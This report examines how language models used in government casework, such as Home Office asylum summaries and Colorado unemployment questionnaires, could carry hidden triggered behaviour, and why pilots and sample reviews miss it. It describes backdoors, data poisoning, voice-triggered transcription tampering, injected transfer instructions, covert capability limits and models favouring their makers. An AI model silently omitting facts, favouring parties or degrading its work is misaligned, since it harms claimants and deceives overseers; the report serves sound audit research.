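# Auditing language models used in government casework for hidden conditional behaviour

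## What would hidden conditional behaviour in government casework look like?

Casework is the part of government that decides individual claims, such as whether a person receives unemployment benefit, a disability pension, a visa or asylum. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) points out that agencies in the United States decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined. Much of the work is reading forms, interview transcripts and sometimes employers' replies before making a decision. Agencies have begun to give some of this reading to large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write new text in response to what they are given.

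Hidden conditional behaviour is behaviour that a model shows only when an undisclosed condition, called the trigger, is met. In casework, a model might summarise nearly everyone's file properly but, for certain people, leave out the fact that decides their claim. The trigger can be a name, a case number, a voice on a recording or a combination of facts that only one claimant's history contains. Caseworkers who use the model every day would see a competent tool, because it would handle almost every file properly.

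### From filing to decision

A worker in Colorado who quits a job and claims unemployment insurance first explains how and why the job ended. The state's labour department notifies the employer, which can supply details or dispute the claim. An adjudicator then considers whether the worker earned enough in the relevant period and whether the job ended through no fault of the worker's own. If the two accounts conflict, the adjudicator sends further questions to one or both sides, a stage called fact-finding that can take weeks. Either side can appeal the result to an administrative law judge. A very small detail can decide the claim. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, a claimant mentions in passing some worry about staffing and safety at work, and the adjudicator has to find out whether that worry meets the legal test for leaving.

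An asylum claim in the United Kingdom follows a similar process, which barristers describe in *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), written for Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation. The applicant attends a screening interview and hands over documents, then sets out the whole claim in detail at a second, substantive interview. A decision-maker at the Home Office, the interior ministry, who may not be the interviewer, then grants or refuses the claim in writing. Applicants who are refused can usually appeal to a tribunal.

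An agency can use a model at almost any of these points. The model can transcribe a recorded interview, or extract dates, wages and reasons from a form. It can also rank or group files. The US Social Security Administration, for example, uses AI to flag possible errors in disability decisions and to batch similar claims. A model can also summarise the transcript for the official who decides, search the policy library, and draft the next round of questions or the final letter.

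How much evidence an omission leaves depends on the job. If a model leaves a fact out of a summary, a reader who checks the transcript can still find it, but if it leaves a question out of a questionnaire, the claimant never gives the answer. A model that ranks cases can keep a file at the bottom of the pile without changing its contents.

### The Home Office: a supplier's closed model

The Home Office uses two AI tools in asylum work. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts into a short document for the decision-maker. These transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Asylum Policy Search uses the ministry's own notes on conditions in applicants' home countries to answer typed queries. The search tool was available to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025, and the summarisation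 tool followed in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) identifies OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model behind both tools. Illingworth (2026) notes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that no published government document names the model.

Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the model, GPT-4o, Microsoft runs it on Azure, Amazon's cloud stores the data, and Methods Analytics worked on the tools' development. The Home Office can read every transcript the model receives and every summary it writes. It also holds the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before it reads a case. But it cannot inspect the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes, or observe the model's internal activity while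 it writes.

The Home Office also does not fully control which model it runs. It has stated that the summarisation tool "does not learn and change based on user interaction". Open Rights Group answers that Microsoft regularly updates and replaces model versions, so the tool's behaviour may change without the Home Office's knowledge. Both statements can be true, because the Home Office's statement covers only changes caused by users, not changes made by the supplier.

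People outside the ministry have much less information. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompts and has released only redacted versions of its data-protection assessments. As of October 2026, Open Rights Group reported that no independent inspection had taken place.

### Colorado: open weights on the agency's own machines

Colorado's labour department took a different approach, in a trial with the US Department of Labor and a research team that included Magesh and colleagues. The team started with Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, an open-weights model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. They fine-tuned it, training it further on a narrower set of examples, to make two tools. One reads a claim and suggests topics worth pursuing. The other, trained on 46,000 examples based on past cases, takes the topics the adjudicator picks and drafts questions for the claimant or the employer.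 Eight adjudicators tried the tools on a sample of 200 old claims, so nobody's benefit depended on the outcome.

Everything ran inside a secure environment that the department controlled, because the agencies required claim data to stay there. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-weight models can let a public body process sensitive data where proprietary ones do not. In Colorado, the arrangement made for privacy also meant that an auditor with access to the environment could examine the weights, read the fine-tuning examples, rerun an old claim, and compare the fine-tuned model with the one Meta released.

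Even so, the department did not know everything about the model it was running. Nobody in Colorado could read the text on which Meta had first trained it. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Cohere also wrote a good deal of the fine-tuning material. They wrote the instructions for each set of historical questions, and the larger Meta model rewrote the questions to improve grammar and precision. The department could read all the fine-tuning material, which the Home Office cannot do with GPT-4o.

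Other agencies have also adopted such tools, but less about their use is public. In *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Robles reported in July 2026 that officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs gave that assurance, while Representative Nikki Budzinski said some employees had found claims-processing technologies producing incorrect information. According to Illingworth, Britain's courts service, prosecution service and schools inspectorate have all entered summarising tools in the government's public register of algorithms. The Home Office has not yet entered its asylum tools.

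### Backdoors, loyalties, errors and bias

A backdoor is a hidden conditional behaviour that somebody has put into a model on purpose. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe the basic kind, in which a model has learned to recognise a trigger phrase and then acts maliciously. Training can also leave a conditional quirk that nobody intended, which is not a backdoor but can deprive a claimant of the same benefit.

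A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency to advance the interests of one person or organisation. Banerjee and Aarne use "sophisticated secret loyalties" only for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf across many situations with no specific trigger. They judged this to be beyond the models of the time but possible in the near future. A loyalty in casework could be much simpler. For example, a model that drafts questions might never propose the ones that would test a large employer's version of events. It could do this without planning or understanding its own situation. The behaviour would appear only in files involving that employer, each of which would look like a routine dispute.

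Ordinary errors have different causes from hidden conditional behaviour. Open Rights Group's barristers cite research showing that language models can lose information from the middle of a long text, struggle to resolve ambiguity, and miss what a speaker implies. These errors depend on the text, so a rambling interview produces a poor summary whoever gives it.

Bias against a group follows a trait that many people share. The same barristers cite findings that models are less accurate about cultures that English-language text describes poorly, which is a clear risk when the speakers are asylum seekers. Rystrøm and colleagues give a simpler example from hand-written software, where a rule that refuses benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment may discriminate against women on maternity leave without mentioning women. With enough cases, an agency can find this kind of bias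 by comparing groups. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least worrying result of tampering because evaluators can bring it out by prompting the model repeatedly on sensitive topics. A backdoor can stay dormant both in the cases an agency compares and under repeated prompting.

Bias is not always easy to distinguish from a hidden rule. A home village or a dialect might be the trigger, so an agency that notices worse summaries for one nationality may not know at first whether anyone intended them to be worse. It is even harder to tell from a single file, because the sentence from page 31 would be missing whether the model failed to process a long transcript properly, handles that dialect badly, or matched a name.

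How well an agency can tell these apart depends on its access to the model. A black-box audit covers only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box audit can also cover its weights and internal activity. The Home Office uses a supplier's closed model, so it can carry out only black-box audits on its own. Colorado's environment allowed both kinds.

### Where a rule can sit, and who could put it there

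The tool a caseworker uses combines a model with software that gives it instructions and documents, and may check or alter its answer before the caseworker sees it. A hidden rule can be in the model or in any part of this software, and different people have access to each.

| Layer | Who could place a rule there | Home Office tools | Colorado trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's developer, an insider, someone who poisons training data, anyone able to swap the model file | Closed to the agency | Open, except for Meta's original training text |
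| System prompt | Staff of the agency or its contractor | Open to the agency, unpublished | Open |
| Output filter, software that screens or changes the model's text | The platform's operator, the contractor, agency technical staff | Open only where the agency runs it | Open, since the whole application ran in-house |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever writes or edits the library | Open: the search tool draws on the ministry's own country notes | Not used: the models worked from the claim record |
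| The filing itself | The claimant, a representative, an employer or another party | Open | Open |

The filing belongs on the list because a trigger will usually appear there, since it contains the name, the number and the facts of the case. It can also contain the rule itself. A language model processes its instructions and the documents it is given as one run of text, so it can follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction. In Colorado, the model received the employer's reply along with the claim, and an employer that disputes a claim has an interest in how the model handles it.

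Access to the weights is therefore not enough to rule out hidden conditional behaviour. Colorado could have examined every weight in its model, found nothing wrong, and still have had a tool that mistreated people because of a line in a prompt. Similarly, finding no fault in the Home Office's prompt would provide no evidence about GPT-4o itself.

Of the people who could plant hidden behaviour, a supplier's insiders have the most direct access. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, and junior engineers who work directly with training data and weights. A data poisoner, who plants text where a developer is likely to collect it, needs no such access but has little control over the result, because the developer may filter the text out. Poisoning can take only a small amount of text. Banerjee and Aarne report an experiment by Anthropic researchers in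 which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, a range that includes the size of model Colorado used. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about model swaps, in which an attacker replaces the legitimate weights with a compromised copy.

Their ranking of likely attackers fits casework less well. They put nation-states first and set aside financially motivated groups because they think the technical effort outweighs the payoff. That reasoning concerns attacks on the most advanced models, where national security is at stake. In casework, editing a prompt or adding a sentence to a filing takes little skill, and an attacker may want to change only a single decision. A contractor's employee with a grudge, an official who takes bribes, or an employer facing claims from many former workers might think it worthwhile. States are still plausible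 attackers, since a government might want a particular exile refused asylum and sent home.

### One missing fact

Asylum law shows why an omission can be enough to mislead a decision-maker. The decision-maker must first decide, on the balance of probabilities, whether the applicant has a characteristic that would cause them to fear persecution and does in fact fear it. They must then decide whether there is a reasonable likelihood of persecution on return. Courts have held that decision-makers must consider everything material, whatever weight it turns out to deserve. Suppose an applicant mentions once, in the middle of a long interview, that police came to her brother's house with her photograph. A summary that omits this contains no false statement, but it reads as though the authorities have never looked for her.

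Very little in the Home Office's arrangements would reveal the gap. In the pilot, the summary gave no references to the transcript, so a reader could not trace its contents to their source. Applicants, who would know what was missing, do not see the summary. Illingworth found that under the Home Office's own marking scheme, leaving out the most important facts affects a summary's score but cannot by itself make the summary fail.

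The minister Alex Norris told Parliament on 28 April, in the Home Office's written answer *Asylum* (2026), that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim. If they all do so carefully, an omission from the summary does not harm the applicant. But this requirement does not oblige them to compare the evidence with the summary, and Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers have no duty to verify the tool's output against the original material.

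The time saving is also hard to reconcile with the assurance. In the pilot, officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average than officials without it. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record, and the barristers argue much the same. This may be slightly too strong, because users told the Home Office that the summary refreshed their memory and oriented them, and people do read faster when they know what a document is about. But they also read for what they expect to find, and they have least reason to expect a fact that the summary left out. None of the 11 users whom the Home Office interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but people are bad at reporting what they failed to notice.

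The Colorado adjudicators sent the model's draft questions unedited only 22% of the time, so they clearly did not just accept its output. Yet four of the eight said the tool often or sometimes helped them find topics they might otherwise have missed. If the model had withheld a topic, those four could easily have failed to ask about it.

The same mechanism can also favour a person. A model might drop an employer's allegation of misconduct from one claimant's summary, or leave an awkward inconsistency out of another's. Sometimes a single omission favours one party and harms another, since in a disputed unemployment claim what hurts the worker tends to help the employer. Favouritism is likely to last longer than mistreatment, because the person who gains has no reason to complain and may not know it happened.

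### Fifty people in a million

Suppose an agency handles 1,000,000 claims a year, one per person, and a language model summarises each file for the adjudicator who decides the claim. This scale is realistic. Colorado's records held more than 3.3 million job-separation issues from claims submitted since January 2022, and Illingworth cites a figure of 17,515 asylum cases a month on average for the Home Office, or about 210,000 a year.

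For 999,950 of the year's claimants, the model summarises the case as usual, with its ordinary mistakes. For 50 particular claimants, or one in 20,000, it omits a fact that would have changed the adjudicator's decision. The fact is still in the original file, and the summaries are fluent and contain only true sentences. Each of the 50 files only once, so there is no second summary of the same person's case to compare with the first. They have no reason to know of one another, and the agency does not know that the rule exists or whose names would trigger it.

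## Can a model single out one person, and has a deployed model done so?

Deployed systems have treated particular names differently from everyone else's. In late November 2024, users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, noticed that it would not write "David Mayer" and instead broke off with an error message and ended the conversation. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported getting the same result with the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Users found three more names: Brian Hood (an Australian mayor), David Faber (a television news anchor) and Guido Scorza. Other names worked normally.

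Anyone who typed one of these names would notice the effect, whereas a reader could easily miss a fact left out of a summary. Other deployed systems have come closer to that kind of quiet omission, but in most of them the behaviour depended on a subject or a company rather than a person. Most of the evidence that a single person's name or voice can trigger a hidden rule comes from laboratory studies.

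### ChatGPT's blocked names

The rule was in an output filter, not in the model. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which other organisations use to connect their own software to its models. An agency that used the API would have avoided the problem. But if an agency's staff used the ordinary app while its technicians tested the API, the technicians would have tested a system without the rule.

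Ars Technica first came across the block on Hood's name in mid-2023, more than a year before it became widely known. Hood had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely stated that he went to prison for bribery, when in fact he had exposed other people's misconduct. Turley had also complained publicly about a false accusation. Ars Technica inferred that OpenAI blocked the names after complaints like these. OpenAI did not confirm this. It told The New York Times that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy, and that a tool had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024). OpenAI unblocked that name. Turley told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him.

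A block on a name affects everyone who has that name. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. In casework, a name trigger aimed at one claimant would also affect other claimants with the same name. That would harm more people, but it would give an auditor a slightly better chance of noticing the trigger.

The filter also reacted to names in material that users gave ChatGPT to read. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that a barely legible "David Mayer" in an image stopped a session. Someone who could add such a name to a document could therefore stop ChatGPT from processing it, and the user might never find out why.

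### Grok and its owner

In February 2025, the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly included an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A user who asked about misinformation could still get a fluent answer, but without the sources that counted against the two named people. This is closer to the case of an asylum summary that leaves out a fact.

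Users of X found the instruction because xAI makes Grok's system prompts public. As Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that Musk had not been involved and that xAI had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. If this account is accurate, one employee was able to change what Grok told the public about two powerful men without needing anyone else's approval.

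Grok 4, released in July 2025, showed a similar tendency that nobody had written into its prompt. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". Users of X had already noticed this behaviour, which they could see because Grok displayed its searches and some of its reasoning. The system prompt told the model to look for sources representing all sides and did not mention Musk's opinions.

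Willison's best guess was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so often looked up Musk's views when asked for its own. xAI gave almost the same explanation a few days later. The system prompt identified xAI as the model's builder but contained no instruction to consult Musk's views, so the tendency probably came from the weights. The condition was fairly narrow, since The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that the model did this on subjects such as abortion and immigration but not when asked about the best type of mango.

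The model's behaviour was also inconsistent. In one user's run, it looked up Grok's own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, he got a long comparison table. An auditor who asked the question only once, or in slightly different words, could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong. Any model's output can change when the same input is run again, and in this case that natural variation partly hid the condition.

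xAI responded by adding a line to the system prompt, telling the model not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also said that a fix to the underlying model was in the works. Until that fix arrived, the prompt was holding back a tendency that remained in the weights, and an organisation running the model under its own prompt would not have had that protection.

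Grok's favouritism later became much easier to see. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported that the chatbot had called Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk said users had manipulated Grok with their prompts.

### Models that go easier on their makers

A weaker preference can be impossible to notice in a single conversation. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked them to discuss the stories in 25 different ways. Other models graded how favourable each answer was, without being told which model had written it. The researchers then tested whether each company's models gave more favourable answers about their own maker than the other grades would predict.

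Finke and Casper found that models from four companies were more favourable to their own maker than to others. A score of 1 would mean that a model was always entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. Finke and Casper found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google. One of the three OpenAI models tested was GPT-4o, which the Home Office reportedly uses.

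Their experiment does not reveal the cause. A company might have deliberately trained its models to protect its reputation, or done so accidentally, for example by training them on text written by its own employees. Finke and Casper also consider that a model might have developed the tendency without any encouragement from the company. The newest models showed the least partiality at all four companies. That may be real progress, but newer models are also better at recognising a test.

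Few benefit claims involve an AI company, so this preference would seldom matter in casework. It might matter if a former employee of the model's maker claimed unemployment insurance and the two sides disagreed about why the job had ended. Finke and Casper tested discussions of the news rather than benefit claims, so the effect may not carry over to casework. But they needed thousands of answers to establish a preference that no single answer would have proved, and an agency looking for a preference for one employer might have only a few dozen files.

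### Weaker answers without notice

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a rule that users were not told about. When the system detected a request about developing the most advanced AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, it limited the quality of its help. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, notes that the model's other restrictions were visible. Users who asked about certain cybersecurity or biology topics saw a notice that a less powerful model was answering.

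Anthropic had disclosed the rule in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanied the model, so nobody had to discover it by experiment. The rule was therefore not strictly a hidden conditional behaviour, though a customer who had not read that paragraph would have had no way of knowing about it. Anthropic estimated that the rule would affect 0.03% of traffic, or about one request in 3,300, which is six times as frequent as 50 files in a million.

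Researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that it had wanted to release the model quickly, and that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because users can probe it. It said an invisible one can be narrower, with very few false positives. Somebody planting a rule against a claimant would have the same reason to hide it. People who do not know about a rule do not look for its limits, so it can be narrow enough to leave almost everyone else unaffected.

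### DeepSeek-R1 and a system in Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the most detailed study of a deployed model whose work got worse when it received irrelevant information about a group of people. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January 2025. It ran the raw weights without the extra controls that DeepSeek's app or API might add.

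The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 variants of the system prompt. Some variants described who the code was for, such as a financial institution, and some added a place or a group, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs. These details were irrelevant to the programming. The researchers ran every combination five times, or 30,250 requests per model. Another language model graded the security of the code. The grader's accuracy at identifying vulnerable code was 91% on 85 answers that a human also graded.

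DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or about 8 percentage points. With 250 answers per variant, the difference is about 20 insecure programs.

In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Lawfare), Uren (2025) suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its worst results. The 27.2% figure comes from one very specific scenario, and Uren could find no corresponding rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet in other settings. The objection is serious because a few of the 121 variants will score well above average by chance, so the highest result is a poor guide to a typical one. CrowdStrike does report statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet,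 the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. It is therefore reasonable to believe that there was an effect, but not that it was usually as large as in the headline result.

The refusals are stronger evidence. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. It often planned the task in detail in its reasoning, then refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike was running the weights alone, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

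CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions may have given certain names negative associations, which affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment. If this explanation is right, nobody chose the triggers, and DeepSeek could not have given an auditor a list of them.

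The behaviour also appeared in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers. In CrowdStrike's tests, this model was often more biased than R1. An agency's model can therefore acquire conditional behaviour by training on the answers of another model, even one the agency has never used. Colorado's fine-tuning examples included text written by models from three companies, none of them DeepSeek.

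CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 on coding rather than casework, so its results do not show whether the model would summarise a Tibetan's asylum interview badly. CrowdStrike also advised companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough. That advice applies to casework too.

### No case from government casework

None of these incidents happened in government casework, and most of the ways people discovered them would not work there. ChatGPT's users could type in any name and compare results in public. xAI published Grok's prompts, and Grok displayed its searches. An asylum applicant sees neither the Home Office's prompts nor the summary of the interview, and a caseworker has no reason to run one person's transcript under another person's name. An omission in an asylum file could therefore go unnoticed for far longer than a chatbot's error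 message.

### One name in the laboratory

Researchers have built planted models, which have a known hidden behaviour, to test how precisely a model can single someone out. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, used two small open-weight models to classify security alerts as harmless or malicious. This resembles claims triage, because the model reads a short record and decides whether a human needs to look at it. The trigger was the user name Alice, and both planted models dismissed every malicious alert from that user.

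The backdoor caused only part of that failure. Properly trained versions of the same models also missed malicious alerts from Alice, 20% of them in one model and 71% in the other. The second model therefore missed most of these alerts even without the backdoor, which only made it miss the rest.

The experiment also does not show whether the planted models treated other users properly. Both scored 82.7% on the general test, compared with about 18% for the original models before any training for the task. But 85% of the ordinary alerts were harmless, so a model that dismissed every alert would have scored about as well. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how many malicious alerts from other users the planted models caught. They show that a model can fail one named person completely and still get a respectable score, but not that it can do so while treating other users properly. *Narrow Secret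 Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studies the opposite kind of planted behaviour, loyalty to one politician.

### One voice

The best evidence of selectivity comes from speech-to-text models. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in such models, using one person's natural voice as the trigger. The person can say anything, and the attacker does not need access to the recording. Their main target was the actor Judi Dench, and they tested the models on real recordings from sessions they had kept out of the training data.

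In the simplest version, the model replaced whatever Dench said with a fixed phrase. With this behaviour planted, Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, replaced the speech in 90.2% of her clips and 1.7% of clips from other speakers. Parakeet, a model from Nvidia, did so in 97.0% of her clips and none from the comparison speakers. Parakeet still transcribed ordinary speech almost as accurately as before, so routine use would have given little sign of tampering.

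For four other actors, Whisper's success rate ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%, and false positives stayed below 1%. Two models that combine speech recognition with a language model had more false positives. On one collection of ordinary recordings, one model produced the fixed phrase for about a fifth of utterances by people who were not the target, and the other did so for about a quarter, which any user would notice.

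A backdoor of this kind can also affect people who sound like the target. When Krčo and colleagues tested the 16 speakers whose voices were closest to the actor Naomi Watts's, 10.9% of their clips set off the backdoor in Whisper, and ten of the speakers set it off at least once. In casework, the people affected this way would be bystanders unknown to the attacker.

Replacing a whole statement with a fixed phrase would alarm any caseworker, so a second experiment is more relevant. There, the model kept most of what Dench said but added or removed a "not". It succeeded in 35% of Dench's clips where such a change was possible, and made the same kind of change in 1.6% of other speakers' clips. The model also became much worse at transcribing speech in general, and the share of words it got wrong on one standard test rose from 6.7% to 19.7%. An agency that compared the model with the original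 would probably have seen that something was wrong, but not that one speaker was the target.

For that speaker, a success rate of 35% could still do serious harm. An asylum applicant may say dozens of times in an interview that she did or did not do something. If a third of those statements were reversed, the transcript would contradict itself, and a decision-maker might conclude that she was lying.

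### What this means for transcribed hearings

Many agencies base decisions on what someone said in an interview or hearing. If a model produces the transcript, every later reader depends on it, including any second model that summarises it. Krčo and colleagues tested this by having the backdoored model append to the target's words an instruction to transfer $5,000. Whisper did so in more than nine out of ten of Dench's clips. The researchers then gave the transcripts to AI agents without backdoors. These agents, including GPT-4o, made the transfer for between about half and more than 80% of the altered transcripts, depending on the agent. A summarising model without a backdoor can therefore still produce a harmful result from a corrupted transcript.

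The trigger is the speaker's voice, which is on the recording but not in the transcript. Reading the transcript will therefore not set off the rule, and neither will an identity swap, in which an auditor changes the name on the file and runs the summary again. To find the alteration, somebody has to check the transcript against the recording, either by listening to it or by running it through a different transcription model. Neither check is possible if the agency deletes its recordings after transcribing them.

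Telephone hearings offer limited protection. When Krčo and colleagues restricted the audio to a telephone line's frequency range, Whisper's average success rate with Dench's voice fell from 90.2% to 53.2%. The result varied greatly between repetitions, so an agency could not rely on this protection. Background noise and moderate echo made much less difference.

They also tried two defences. The first was to train the planted model further on ordinary, correctly transcribed speech. In Whisper, this cut the backdoor's success rates for two targets from 55.4% and 66.4% to 2.3% or less, even when the new recordings did not include the target. It worked much less well on one of the models that combine speech recognition with a language model, where one set of recordings reduced the average success rate only from about 46% to 32%. In that model, the backdoor disappeared for both targets only when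 the new recordings included their voices, which an agency cannot ensure if it does not know whose voice is the trigger.

The second defence was to disguise the voice before the model received it. This cut the attack's success rate on Whisper to 7.3% or less. But when the researchers assumed that the attacker had prepared for the disguise, the rate rose again to between 52.6% and 99.1%.

### How much poisoned text, and how long a backdoor lasts

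The speech experiments assume an attacker who can alter a model directly, but a data poisoner does not need that access. The 250-document experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of different sizes, each on an amount of text suited to its size. The largest model had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same number of poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree.

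Souly and colleagues found that a larger collection of training text does not make a model safer from poisoning. Earlier research had assumed that it would, because an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the text. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, although a poisoner there would need access to a much smaller and more closely guarded collection, such as Colorado's.

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, so applying the 250-document figure to the biggest models is an extrapolation. The finding also does not show that 250 documents could install any behaviour an attacker might want. In the speech experiments, a fixed phrase was much easier to install than a change that depended on what the person had said. Leaving the one decisive fact out of a claimant's summary also depends on the content of the case,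 and is probably harder to install than adding a "not".

Whether a backdoor survives later training is less settled. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that survived the standard safety training of the time, including training with human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to train it away. Karlsen and Eilertsen take this to mean that further training on clean data is not enough to remove a backdoor. In the later tests on speech models, ordinary further training nearly removed the backdoor from Whisper but left much of it in another model. Krčo and colleagues also cite research from 2026 in which fine-tuning was itself the trigger, so a model behaved normally until its new owner trained it further.

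This uncertainty affects any agency that adapts a downloaded model. If Meta's model had contained a backdoor when Colorado downloaded it, the fine-tuning could have removed it, left it alone or activated it. Tests on the original model would not have shown which.

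## Why do accuracy tests and random case reviews miss it?

The Home Office and Colorado's labour department both tried their tools on a limited number of cases, measured the results and asked staff for their opinions. Checks like these are good at finding faults that affect many cases, but poor at finding a rule that affects 50 people in a million, because a sample will probably include none of those people. Even if it includes one, the reviewer will see what looks like an ordinary mistake.

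### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office tried its summarisation tool for two eight-week periods in 2024, in two decision-making units it chose because they were available. In the first period, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. The group with the tool logged 334 cases, and the comparison group logged 95.

Technical specialists in the pilot checked every summary before a decision-maker could use it. They judged that 9% were inaccurate or had information missing, and staff handled those cases in the usual way instead. This was the pilot's most thorough check, and it could have caught a planted omission, but the specialists would probably have treated the omission as an ordinary error and withdrawn the summary. The published evaluation gives only the overall percentage, not what the faults were or whose cases they affected.

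The pilot's other results therefore describe the tool after specialists had removed its worst output. Even then, 23% of users surveyed (about six of the 26 with usable replies) said they were not fully confident in the summaries. While 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, only 42% said it gave them the right amount of information.

The Home Office checked the quality of decisions by taking a dip-sample, a small selection of finished decisions, from both groups. Reviewers upheld a similar proportion in each group, and none of their reasons for faulting a decision concerned the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions, but did not publish how many were reviewed. The reviewers might have missed a hidden omission. A reviewer who relied on the summary would have found the decision reasonable, and one who checked the transcript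 could have blamed the decision-maker for overlooking a fact.

The Home Office also looked for unequal outcomes. It found no significant difference between the two groups for the most common nationality, but had too few cases to test every characteristic, and recommended continued monitoring. A larger pilot would make it easier to compare nationalities, but would not help much with finding a rule about one person, because there is no group to compare. If the Home Office had drawn its 334 cases at random from the million in the running example, it would have had about a 1.7% chance of including any of the 50 affected people.

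### The Colorado trial

Colorado's trial had a stronger design. Magesh and colleagues had eight adjudicators alternate weekly between working with and without the tool, and randomly chose which condition each started with. Four adjudicators drafted questions for each of the 200 old claims, two with the tool and two without. They produced 788 drafts, slightly fewer than planned because one adjudicator was promoted partway through. Six reviewers from the department's quality-assurance team and senior management then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts, without knowing who or what had written them.

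All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved them an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.8). Reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with the tool and drafts written without it (p = 0.37). Only half of the adjudicators thought the tool saved time, so a mistaken belief about speed does not fully explain their approval. An agency that had only asked its staff would have concluded that the trial was a success.

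Comparing the tool with past practice would also have been misleading. In 54% of 90 comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires the department had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But reviewers also preferred the questionnaires that the trial's adjudicators wrote without the tool to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest that these adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, had more time because they faced no backlog, or taken more care because they were in a trial.

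The overall result also hid a difference between adjudicators. Two of them said the tool often helped them find new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. The researchers found this by grouping the adjudicators by their survey answers, but an auditor looking for a hidden rule does not know which groups of claimants to compare.

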